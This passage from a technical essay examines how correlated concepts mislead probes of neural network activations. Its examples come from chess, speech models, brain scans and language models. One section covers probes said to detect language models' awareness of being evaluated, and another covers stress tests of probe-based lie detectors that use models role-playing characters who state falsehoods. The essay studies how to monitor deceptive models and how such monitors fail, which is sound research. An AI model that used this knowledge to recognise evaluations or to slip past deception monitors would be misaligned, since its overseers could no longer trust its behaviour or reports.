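The Hex agent's behaviour seemed to improve before the probes did, but *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order in OLMo 3 32B. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked it which one. They also used a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. After the first 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was 98.3 per cent accurate, while the model was at chance, 11.1 per cent. By the end of its main training, the model reached 89.6 per cent and the probe 99.1 per cent.

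Correlated concepts are less of a worry here than in most probing studies, because the researchers choose which sentence to alter and the text stays the same. But the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time even on the untrained network, compared with 11.3 per cent when they shuffled the labels. A random network carries traces of the alteration forward, so the network did not have to learn much of what the probe detects. The gap between the trained and untrained networks also depends on the setting. When Rubin and colleagues altered a later layer, the trained model answered correctly only 37.7 per cent of the time.

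Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show that even "the model can't use it yet" can mean more than one thing. Each of their prompts paired six names with six tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one name's task. They drew the names and tasks afresh for each prompt, so a probe could not learn which task usually goes with a name. When the model answered wrongly, they also moved its activations towards either the correct answer or the probe's prediction. The table gives results for Pythia-1.4B, with the probe's accuracy measured on a separate set of prompts.

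| Training step | Probe right when the model is wrong | Errors corrected by moving towards the right answer | Errors corrected by moving towards the probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 3% | 1% |
| 8,000 | 23% | 80% | 19% |
| 143,000 | 83% | 89% | 64% |

Guessing among the six tasks would give 17 per cent in the first column, and moving the activations in a random direction corrected at most 8 per cent of errors. At step 8,000, the probe was still little better than guessing, but moving the activations towards the right answer already worked, probably because the model had learned to turn a direction in its activations into a word. This experiment cannot show when the model learned which task goes with which name, which is a separate ability. The layers also differed between checkpoints, and in a larger Pythia model the intervention became effective more gradually.

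*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trains a probe at each checkpoint to predict the correct next word. When the probe succeeds and the model fails, the paper takes this as a sign that the information is present before the model can act on it. A counterexample from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows that the information may already be in the model's output scores when its answer is wrong. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, and suppose the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always chooses answer 0, but Z can be worked out from that score. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's final activations and another on its output scores. On the fully trained model's errors, they found no clear advantage for the classifier trained on activations.

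### Comparing two curves

A difference between two concepts' curves is often better evidence than the onset date of either. In a false onset, J's curve is a smaller copy of K's, so the two coincide once each is divided by its final value. If J's score rises while K's stays flat, K alone cannot explain the rise, unless the layer has started to encode a nonlinear function of K that predicts J better. K alone also cannot explain a score for J above r² times K's, with the same exception. If the correlation r is 0.8 and K's score is 0.95, that limit is about 0.61.

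In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case in which only the probe's score jumped. They trained a small transformer on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "the capital of France, Paris". In 99 per cent of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A linear probe, trained and tested on equal numbers of true and false sequences, began to tell the two kinds apart only after about 7,500 batches, when its score rose abruptly.

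Memorisation had been nearly complete for thousands of batches by then, so it cannot explain the jump. Nor did the artificial data contain differences in style or topic that the probe could have picked up. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the second memorised attribute when the first was false, as expected if it had learned that errors occur together. Here, the concept seems to have become decodable when the network learned to use it.

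The pattern is much less clear in a full-sized model. When Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the recall of facts and the probe's AUROC for truth mostly rose together:

| Training step | Facts recalled | Probe's AUROC for truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

False statements also tend to combine words that rarely appear together, so this probe may partly detect unfamiliar combinations, which a model can recognise better as it memorises more facts. Small differences in the curve are also hard to interpret, because the untrained model's AUROC was 0.12 below chance (0.5), and late in training the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.78 before recovering.

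Truth may not become decodable at a single point in training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the error of a truth probe on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of training and 0.105 at the end of the second. The point at which truth counts as decodable would therefore depend on the choice of error threshold within this range.

Comparing curves also cannot rule out unmeasured confounders. Suppose a network never learns J, but it learns K at 10,000 steps and an unrelated property M at 50,000, and J has a correlation of 0.6 with each. J's score rises to 0.36 at 10,000 steps and to 0.72 at 50,000. Its curve matches neither K's nor M's and looks like the curve of a concept learned in two stages.

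Correlation is less of a problem for claims that a concept is not yet decodable, because it can raise the best probe's score but cannot hide a concept that the layer encodes linearly. If a well-fitted probe for J scores close to zero at 16,000 steps, the layer does not linearly encode J, or anything strongly correlated with it, at that step. If the score rises later, the step at which it rises is the earliest at which the layer could have started to encode J linearly. This doesn't rule out an earlier nonlinear representation, or a linear one that a heavily penalised probe missed.

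*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) dates features by when they start to affect the model's performance rather than when they become decodable. It trains a single set of features on the activations of several checkpoints together and estimates how much each feature matters to the task at each checkpoint. People still have to work out which concept a feature corresponds to, and correlated concepts can mislead them there too.

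## Which controls detect a correlated concept?

Researchers usually check a probe by comparing its score with a baseline, such as the same probe's score on the raw input or on random labels. The comparison exposes a confounder only if the confounder also raises the baseline. Most standard baselines don't detect a confounder that the network has learned.

### Baselines without the trained network

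A probe on the raw input detects confounders that are linearly decodable there. For example, a weighted sum over the squares gives the half of the board the queen is on. If a probe for "the queen can be captured" relies only on that half, a probe on the raw board does equally well, and the first probe's score is no longer impressive. The control misses AlphaZero's estimate of how an exchange will end, because no weighted sum over the squares gives that estimate. A probe that relies on it easily beats one on the raw board.

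Probing an untrained network also reveals confounders that can be decoded from random layers. Suppose a probe for J has an R² of 0.05 on the untrained network and 0.60 on the trained one. Training has changed the layer in a way that helps to predict J, but the network may have learned only a confounder. A confounder that has a correlation of 0.8 with J would allow an R² of up to 0.64.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy used a more demanding baseline in 2021. Like Kumar and colleagues, they trained networks on data in which every example had the same value of the concept. According to Belinkov, probes could still learn to predict the concept, but this result doesn't show what the probes detected.

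### Random labels and selectivity

The random-label control from the AlphaZero study can also serve as the baseline for a score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, shuffles the labels ten times and averages the probe's error. For targets with a range of values, it reports

1 − (error on the real labels) / (error on the shuffled labels).

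With squared error, a probe on shuffled labels can't be expected to do better than predicting the average, so the score with this control is roughly the ordinary R². A layer that encodes only a confounder scores about r² with or without the control.

For a balanced yes/no concept, accuracy on random labels is about 50 per cent. If J and K agree in 90 per cent of inputs, a probe that detects only K is 90 per cent accurate on J, which gives it a selectivity of 40 points, compared with 50 for a perfect probe for J. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the activations encode the property being probed, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes it to indicate that they do.

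*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a harder test for probes of words. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. In the control for part-of-speech tagging, the label is one of 45 grammatical tags. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The table gives results in per cent for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

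| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network probe predicts random tags almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations while the probe trains, was the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

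Control tasks do help with one confounder, word identity. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

Other confounders can produce misleadingly high selectivity. Suppose a layer encodes only the tag each word has most often. A probe would be right whenever a word has its usual tag, which is most of the time. It would do badly on the control task, because all words with the same usual tag would have the same activations. Selectivity would therefore be high, even though the layer contains no information about a word's role in its sentence.

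Selectivity also depends on the information in the activations, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gets its labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper. Another test in the paper indicated the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. But the random labels are a function of the word, and the activations do contain information about the word.

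Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to build such a task for properties of whole sentences. Chess positions would pose the same problem, because most occur only once, so a probe has no recurring item to memorise. The AlphaZero study's random labels and the Hex study's scrambled boards avoid this problem, but neither holds a confounder fixed.

### The cost of describing the labels

Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), measure a probe's effort and accuracy together by counting the bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes two standard ways to compute this. The variational method adds the probe's prediction error, measured in bits, to a penalty for how far its weights have moved from a simple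 starting assumption. The online method goes through the examples in order. At each step it trains the probe on the examples so far, predicts the next label and adds

−log₂ p

to the total, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that learns slowly makes costly predictions for longer, so its total is higher even if its final accuracy is the same.

Suppose there are 10,000 labels, half of them "yes". Random labels take one bit each to encode, or 10,000 bits in total. If the layer encodes J clearly, the first few examples account for almost all of the code length. If it encodes only K, which agrees with J in 90 per cent of cases, each label takes 0.47 bits once the probe has learned K, or about 4,700 bits in total. This is less than half the code length for random labels, so a layer that encodes only K passes this test too.

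Comparing code lengths across layers can even favour the confounder, K. When labels are few, a layer with a clear signal for K can give a shorter code than one with a faint signal for J, because the probe needs most of the examples to learn to find J. However, Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which short codes for a property went along with predictions consistent with that property. Description length may therefore be a better hint than accuracy that the network uses a property, but the hint would apply to whatever property the probe detected, which could be K.

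### The exclusive-or of unrelated features

Even without a confounder, passing these controls is weak evidence that a network computes a concept for some purpose. The exclusive-or of two yes/no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is, as in the earlier example of bishops on opposite colours. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe that uses only the two features can get at most three of them right, so it can exceed 75 per cent accuracy only if the layer represents something beyond the two features themselves.

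*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested linear probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The dataset contained statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, half prefixed with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". There is no obvious reason for the model to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not". Yet the probes decoded such combinations with perfect or near-perfect accuracy, although the author had set out to show that they would not be linearly decodable.

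The author then shuffled the model's parameters. Probes could still decode the two simple features, but they could not decode the exclusive-or with accuracy above the 75 per cent baseline. An untrained-network control would therefore have supported the idea that the model had learned the exclusive-or.

Replies to the post make the finding look less general. One commenter tried a different model and a much larger set of product reviews. The probes exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on each feature but never exceeded 75 per cent on the exclusive-or. Another commenter reported that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75 per cent only in the last layer and at one checkpoint.

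Commenters also noticed that some of the original probes scored well below 50 per cent, which should not happen with independent test data. The author agreed that splitting a set of only 1,500 statements and 1,500 negations had made the test examples depend on the training examples. This dependence probably doesn't explain the high scores, because a statement and its negation had the same speaker and so have opposite exclusive-ors. A probe that learned to associate a city with one label from either of them would tend to get the other wrong.

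One commenter suggested that the exclusive-or is decodable as a by-product of interference between features. If two features rely on some of the same parts of the network, the network may compute one of them slightly differently when the other is present. With 5,120 activations, a probe needs only a small, systematic difference. On this account, the network has no separate step for computing the exclusive-or.

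Where this happens, a probe also has many more confounders to use. Any yes/no function of two features is a weighted sum of the features, their exclusive-or and a constant. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, and a function of one of these pairs may well be correlated with J even if none of the hundred features is.

### Putting the confounder into the test

To test for K, we need a baseline that already benefits from K. We can get one by shuffling J's labels only among inputs with the same value of K.

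*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses shuffled labels as a control in a study of activations taken from a language model's written reasoning. The probes predict which activations will succeed when patched into the model. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position is a confounder. Shuffling the labels within each position keeps the correlation between position and success but removes any other link between activations and success. A probe that relied on position alone would do equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels, with an average difference in AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

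The paper's other control assigns one random label to each position. This control is less convincing because a probe that can only distinguish early positions from late ones might fit the steady decline in success better than it fits a random pattern. Shuffling within positions avoids this problem, but the confounder must have few enough values that each has many examples.

Conditional probing does not need such groups. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, credit it to a 2021 paper by Hewitt and others and describe it as a way to control for correlated features. The researcher gives the probe the confounder along with the activations, for instance the identity of the word when probing for its part of speech. The result to report is the gain over a probe that has only the confounder:

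G = R²(K and z) − R²(K).

Suppose the layer encodes only K, and J has a correlation of 0.8 with K. An ordinary probe for J reaches an R² of 0.64. But predicting J from the known value of K already gives 0.64, and the activations add nothing, so G is 0. If the layer encoded J perfectly, G would be 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

The test is only as good as the labels for K. Suppose they are M = K + e, where e is random error with variance s². The labels alone now give an R² of r²/(1 + s²), while the layer still has the exact value of K and gives r². The difference is a false gain:

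G = r² − r²/(1 + s²) = r²(1 − ρ), with ρ = 1/(1 + s²).

Here ρ is the reliability of the labels, the share of their variance that comes from K. With r = 0.8, the false gain grows as follows.

| Reliability of K's labels | Gain when the layer encodes only K |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |

The danger is greatest when J and K are almost the same. At a correlation of 0.95, a perfect representation of J gains only 0.10 with exact labels, and a layer that encodes only K gains 0.09 if a tenth of the variance in K's labels is error. A gain of 0.09 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the labels are. This matters less in chess, where a program can compute most concepts exactly, than in images or text that people have labelled.

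A false gain can also appear if J depends on K nonlinearly and the baseline probe is linear. Giving the baseline a separate weight for each value of K fixes this. But if the concepts are entangled, so that K determines J by definition, G is always 0, whatever the network represents.

### Predicting the activations from the concepts

Like Haufe and colleagues, Shen and colleagues predict the activations from the concepts. Their encoding probe is a regression on many labelled features at once, with a penalty on squared weights. They measure the share of the activations' variance that the regression leaves unexplained on test data. To find what one group of features contributes beyond all the others, they remove that group, refit and record how much this share rises.

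The calculation is easy for two layers without noise. One encodes J and K along perpendicular directions of equal length, and the other encodes only K. The correlation between J and K is again 0.8.

| Share of the layer's variance | Layer encodes J and K | Layer encodes only K |
|---|---|---|
| Only J explains it | 0.18 | 0 |
| Only K explains it | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Either could explain it | 0.64 | 0.64 |

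Removing J raises the unexplained share by 0.18 in the first layer and does not change it in the second, so the method distinguishes the two layers. The shared part is 0.64 in both. It comes equally from J and K in one layer and entirely from K in the other, but the regression cannot show how it is divided.

Shen and colleagues first tried the method on wav2vec2, a speech model, using about 230,000 short slices of audiobook recordings. In a version they had trained to identify speakers, the features could predict almost nothing about the top layers once speaker identity was removed. Removing speech sounds made hardly any difference, but an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers better than chance. So a concept can be decodable even when it accounts for a negligible part of the variance, though the network could still be using that part.

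This experiment is of little use for studying correlation, because the features were hardly correlated. Predictions of the speaker from acoustic and phonetic features together were right only 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.4 per cent for always choosing the most common speaker.

The second experiment is a better test. It measures whether speech models and the language model BERT encode syntax beyond what follows from the words themselves. Removing the syntax features made the activations harder to predict, though removing the vocabulary features had a larger effect. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information that the vocabulary features don't explain.

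It is unclear how much of this is grammar, for two reasons. First, the syntax features include a word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length as well as the word's part of speech. A model could encode position without encoding any grammar, and the method would count it as syntax. Second, the vocabulary features represent the word imperfectly. They are 100-number vectors from which a linear classifier could predict the part of speech only 63 per cent of the time, although many words almost always have the same one. If the vectors lose information about the word that BERT keeps, the method can wrongly attribute that information to the syntax features, as with the false gain.

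Comparisons between groups of features are also uncertain. Compressing the vocabulary vectors to 25 numbers, the size of the acoustic group, reduced their contribution to 57 per cent of its original value, and compressing them to 10 reduced it to 29 per cent. The researchers therefore put more trust in comparing the same group of features across models.

### Giving shared variance to the stronger concept

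ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues tested on skin images, also explains activations from concepts. Unlike the encoding probe, it assigns the shared variance to individual concepts.

1. Put all the concepts into one table, together with the outcome the network was trained to predict, and scale each column and each activation to variance 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations that have the largest covariance with each other. Subtract both from the data and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1 per cent of the total squared covariance.
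3. For each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Regress the activation sum on the top concept, then add the others one at a time. Each concept gets credit only for what it adds to those above it.
4. Multiply these credits by the share of the layer's variance that each pair accounts for, and add them up. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

The rule in step 3 prevents a weak correlate of an important concept from getting much credit. On the skin images, the linear probe's score for the lens border rose with the border's correlation with melanoma, but ICON attributed less than 1 per cent of the output to the border in the last two layers at every correlation. When Rane and colleagues instead trained networks on images with the border, its share of the output rose as they added it to more of the melanomas, reaching 43 per cent when they had added it to 90 per cent of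 them.

In a simulation where 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images, each method's division of importance was compared with the true one. In the two hidden layers tested, ICON assigned 34 and 22 per cent of the importance to the wrong concepts, while the best alternatives assigned 52 and 39 per cent wrongly. One of these alternatives was the drop in R² when a concept is removed, which is essentially what the encoding probe measures. With 500 images, this measure was much less accurate than ICON, and it needed about 5,000 to match ICON in the second of the two layers. For the network's single-number output, it was slightly more accurate than ICON.

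ICON's rule gives the shared variance to the stronger concept. This was usually right in the simulation because the concepts that influenced the images were independent of each other, and most of the correlated concepts had no influence at all. It isn't right when two correlated concepts both matter. In the layer that encodes J and K equally, adding the concepts one at a time gives 0.82 to whichever comes first and 0.18 to the other, and sampling error could determine which comes first. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the shared variance can't be assigned uniquely to one concept, and present the rule as a convention for reducing false alarms.

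Their brain-scan experiments show why such a convention can be useful. In a network that estimates people's age, a linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, presumably because older people are more often retired. ICON attributed 77 per cent of the variance in the network's output to age and almost nothing to employment. A separate test found no significant dependence of the output on employment status once age and the other candidate concepts were known. It did find a dependence for three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

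ICON attributed the output of another network, trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, mainly to sex. Rane and colleagues then retrained the network on a subset of people in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy fell from 60 to 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The smaller training set could explain part of the fall, but we would also expect a fall if the original network had mostly been detecting sex.

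### Confounders without labels

All of these adjustments need labels for the confounder, so they can only correct for confounders that someone has thought of. Suppose a layer encodes only a property U that nobody has labelled. J has a correlation of 0.8 with U, while the labelled confounder K is unrelated to both. Conditional probing then reports a gain of 0.64 for J, removing J from the encoding probe raises the unexplained share by 0.64, and ICON also gives J 0.64. All three results wrongly suggest that the layer represents J.

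The 36 per cent of the variance that stays unexplained might make a careful researcher suspicious. In the brain-age network, the labelled concepts and age together left 22 per cent of the output unexplained. But noise also leaves variance unexplained, and so does a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. Rane and colleagues point out that the unexplained share can indicate that something is missing, but not what.

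## What can be learned from data in which the concepts come apart?

A researcher who has labels for a confounder can skip the statistical adjustment and look at the inputs on which the concept and the confounder disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 chess positions, J is "the opponent's queen can be captured" and K is "the queen is on the capturing player's half of the board". The table shows the results for a probe that detects only J and a probe that detects only K.

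| Positions | Number | Probe that detects J | Probe that detects K |
|---|---|---|---|
| J and K both true | 450 | 100% | 100% |
| Only J true | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Only K true | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Neither true | 450 | 100% | 100% |
| All positions as they come | 1,000 | 100% | 90% |
| Equal numbers from the four groups | 200 | 100% | 50% |
| Only the disagreeing positions | 100 | 100% | 0% |

This test needs no new data if the test set already contains enough cases where the concepts disagree. If they agree on 90 per cent of positions, a test set of 30,000 positions includes about 3,000 where they disagree, and the accuracy measured on those has a standard error of less than one percentage point.

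A probe for J can be right in every case where J and K disagree and still use K. Suppose its score is 0.6J + 0.4K, where J and K are each 1 when true and −1 when false. J has the larger weight, so the sign of the score matches J in all four groups. But the average score also depends on K. It is 1.0 when both are true, 0.2 when only J is true, −0.2 when only K is true and −1.0 when neither is true. Changing K with J fixed moves the score by 0.8, which is twice K's weight.

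Another check is to score the probe against the other concept's labels. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this with probes on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes were almost always right about their own concepts and at chance on the others. But the mixed probe would pass this check too. On equal numbers of examples from the four groups, it is right about J every time and about K half the time, although its weight on K is two thirds of its weight on J.

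Testing an existing probe shows what it detects, but training a new probe to detect J on equal numbers of inputs from the four groups shows more about the layer. If the layer encodes only K, the new probe can't do better than 50 per cent. If it does much better on new inputs from the same four groups, the layer encodes something about J that K doesn't explain, though that could still be another confounder.

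### Evaluation or exam format?

Several researchers have used probes to argue that language models recognise when someone is testing them. These probes are trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built prompts with all four combinations of purpose and format for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained one probe on only the two usual combinations, benchmark questions in benchmark format and ordinary requests in ordinary format, and another on all four.

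| Prompts | Called "evaluation" by the usual probe | Called "evaluation" by the retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications clearly follow the exam format. Rewriting alone doesn't explain its errors, because when a language model rewrote user requests in an academic tone without the exam format, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

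The evidence is weak for Devbunova's conclusion that the retrained probe learned the underlying concept. Both groups of user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did. A probe that recognised material from ShareGPT would therefore do well in all four groups. The test could not reveal this problem because its examples came from the same sources as the training examples. The retrained probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation. The network may not distinguish these prompts from ordinary requests, but the result is still poor for a general detector of evaluations.

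### Setting truth against its confounders

Lie detectors have a similar problem, because a language model's true answers are usually also its most probable answers and the ones that comply with its instructions. To separate these properties, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked three language models to play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the character. The dataset has one true and one false answer from each model to each of 1,486 questions, for a total of 8,916 answers.

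In the models' own replies, the true answers follow an instruction to be a helpful assistant and the false ones follow an instruction to play a character. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting which instruction was given. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the character instruction. The true answer is then less likely than the false one and breaks the instruction.

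Three further tests each set truth against one suspected confounder:

- For likelihood, the model first sees a series of questions in a game that rewards false answers, with mostly false answers filled in. This makes a false answer to the next question more probable than a true one.
- For the character's belief, the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but the instructions leave open whether to say so.
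- For compliance, the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false one follows it. If the rule requires square brackets, for instance, the answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

The study measures performance by AUROC, which here is the share of true-false answer pairs in which the true answer scores higher. If three true answers score 5, 3 and 2 and two false ones score 4 and 1, the true answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A probe that detects only compliance would have an AUROC of 0 on the compliance test, just as a K-reading probe gets every disagreeing position wrong.

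The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The rows describe what each probe learned from.

| Training data | Models' own replies | Both answers after the character instruction | Likelihood test | Belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
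| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe, with truth set against compliance | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chats, which gives the first row. Only one of these nine probes scored above chance on the compliance test, and its AUROC on the models' own replies was 0.20.

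The new probe was trained on examples based on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some examples were true and false statements, with and without "not". The others were answers to yes/no questions that the model had been instructed always to answer wrongly. The training data included both answers to each question, labelled by whether they were true. The false answer followed the instruction, and the model gave it more than 99 per cent of the probability it assigned to the two answers.

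A version of the new probe trained without the chemical symbols used the same two topics as the probe in the first row, but its training data also included the questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. Adding those questions raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.11 to 1.00. The network was the same, so it already contained the information needed to separate truth from compliance.

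The character answers are a better test than the compliance test, despite the perfect score on the latter, because the training data contained no characters but already included conflicts between truth and obeying an instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues also placed the same pairs of answers after the ordinary assistant instruction, where the true answer is again the compliant one. The new probe's AUROC was 0.98 after either instruction. The AUROC of the probe that uses "Did you lie?" was 0.99 after the assistant instruction and 0.33 after the character instruction.

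The new probe didn't always perform best. When both answers came after the character instruction, its average AUROC on Gemma 3 27B was 0.90, while one older probe reached 0.93. Its AUROC was only 0.69 for a character from the world of Harry Potter. A monitor also needs a threshold, and because the researchers calculated AUROC separately for each character, the averages don't show whether a single threshold would work for all of them.

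In this study, the truth and the model's usual belief are still the same for every character question, because the researchers discarded every question that the model answered wrongly as an ordinary assistant. The results therefore cannot show which of the two the probe detects. The difference matters for a lie detector when the model is sincerely mistaken.

### Testing on a new source

A researcher can also test a probe on data from a different source, where many correlations may change at once. This doesn't require a list of confounders. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) studies probes for how well someone writes in a foreign language, on a European scale from A1 for beginners to C2. The 6,049 essays came from nine collections in seven languages. For some collections, knowing which one an essay came from is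 almost enough to tell its level. In one Italian collection, only 2 of 806 essays were above B1, while in one English collection 373 of 488 were.

The study trained linear and nonlinear probes on seven models that turn texts into lists of numbers. It first tested the probes on essays from the same nine collections they were trained on, then repeatedly trained them on eight collections and tested them on the ninth. The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Errors are squared, so a mistake of two levels counts four times as much as a mistake of one. The baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

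| | Same collections | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline from three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

Most of the advantage over counting words and letters disappeared. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute this to the probes having learned properties of the collections, such as their topics and languages. This explanation is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the models lack a general representation of proficiency. The training essays still contained all the correlations, so we would expect the probes to use them even if a better signal was available.

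The ratings also changed meaning between collections. Some came from several raters, some from crowdsourced comparisons and some from the course a student was attending. Even a perfect probe for one standard would score lower on another. The baseline, which uses no activations, fell by 0.11, about half the average probe's fall of 0.21, so part of the probes' loss probably comes from these differences.

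### What balancing costs

Discarding data to balance the groups removes most of the data when J and K nearly always agree. In the chess example, it leaves 200 of the 1,000 positions. If J and K agreed in 99 per cent of cases, it would leave 20. A researcher can instead keep every position and give the rare ones more weight. With 450, 50, 50 and 450 positions in the four groups, weighting gives about the same precision as 360 equally weighted positions, provided the noise is similar in each group.

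*When More is Less* (2023) found a similar drawback in medical classifiers trained on data from two hospitals. In 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital's data had helped, discarding examples to give both hospitals the same rate of disease made performance worse, probably because less data remained. Balancing helped more consistently in comparisons that used equal amounts of data.

The alternative is to construct the missing cases, but artificial inputs can produce unusual activations. If a probe fails on edited chess positions in which J and K disagree, it may have been detecting K, or the layer may represent J differently in strange positions. Testing the probe on edited positions in which J and K agree helps to separate these explanations. If it still works on those, the editing alone probably didn't cause the failure. The Hex study's matched boards could also produce unusual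 activations.

Editing can also add confounders. In Devbunova's study, the language model that rewrote user requests as exam questions sometimes filled in an answer. The usual probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation with these answers left in, and 94 to 95 per cent after Devbunova removed them. The answers had made the probe look less dependent on format than it was.

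Nobody can balance the data for a property they haven't thought of, either. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confounder tests, but its AUROC fell to 0.17 when both answers followed the character instruction. The researchers take this as a sign of further confounders. The three tests may also use such simple questions that they miss the effect of the same confounders in longer answers.

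As the number of confounders grows, there is soon too little data to cover every combination. Ten yes/no confounders and one yes/no concept have 2,048 possible combinations, so 30,000 positions would provide fewer than 15 per combination even if they were spread evenly. Balancing each confounder separately takes less data but leaves their combinations unbalanced. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in both classes, but a classifier can still memorise the pairs. It may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

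Schwartz and Stanovsky add that balancing every combination of features would leave nothing to learn. This is true for a probe because J is itself a function of the input, so balancing J against every function of the input would include balancing it against itself. Someone therefore has to decide which properties count as confounders and which are part of the concept.

### When the rules tie concepts together

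Collecting other photographs would break the correlation between beards and neckties, because some bearded men don't wear ties and some women do. In chess, however, the rules can make some combinations of concepts hard or impossible to produce.

McGrath and colleagues describe one example, a pinned queen. Suppose White is to move, with the king on e1 and the queen on e4. A black rook on e8 attacks the queen, and the rest of the file is empty. A researcher could make "Black threatens to capture the queen" false by moving the queen to d4, but the rook would then check the king. If it were Black's turn, the edited position would be illegal, because White's king cannot be under attack when Black is to move.

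McGrath and colleagues' claim that the check is unavoidable is true of moving the queen off the file, but other edits avoid it:

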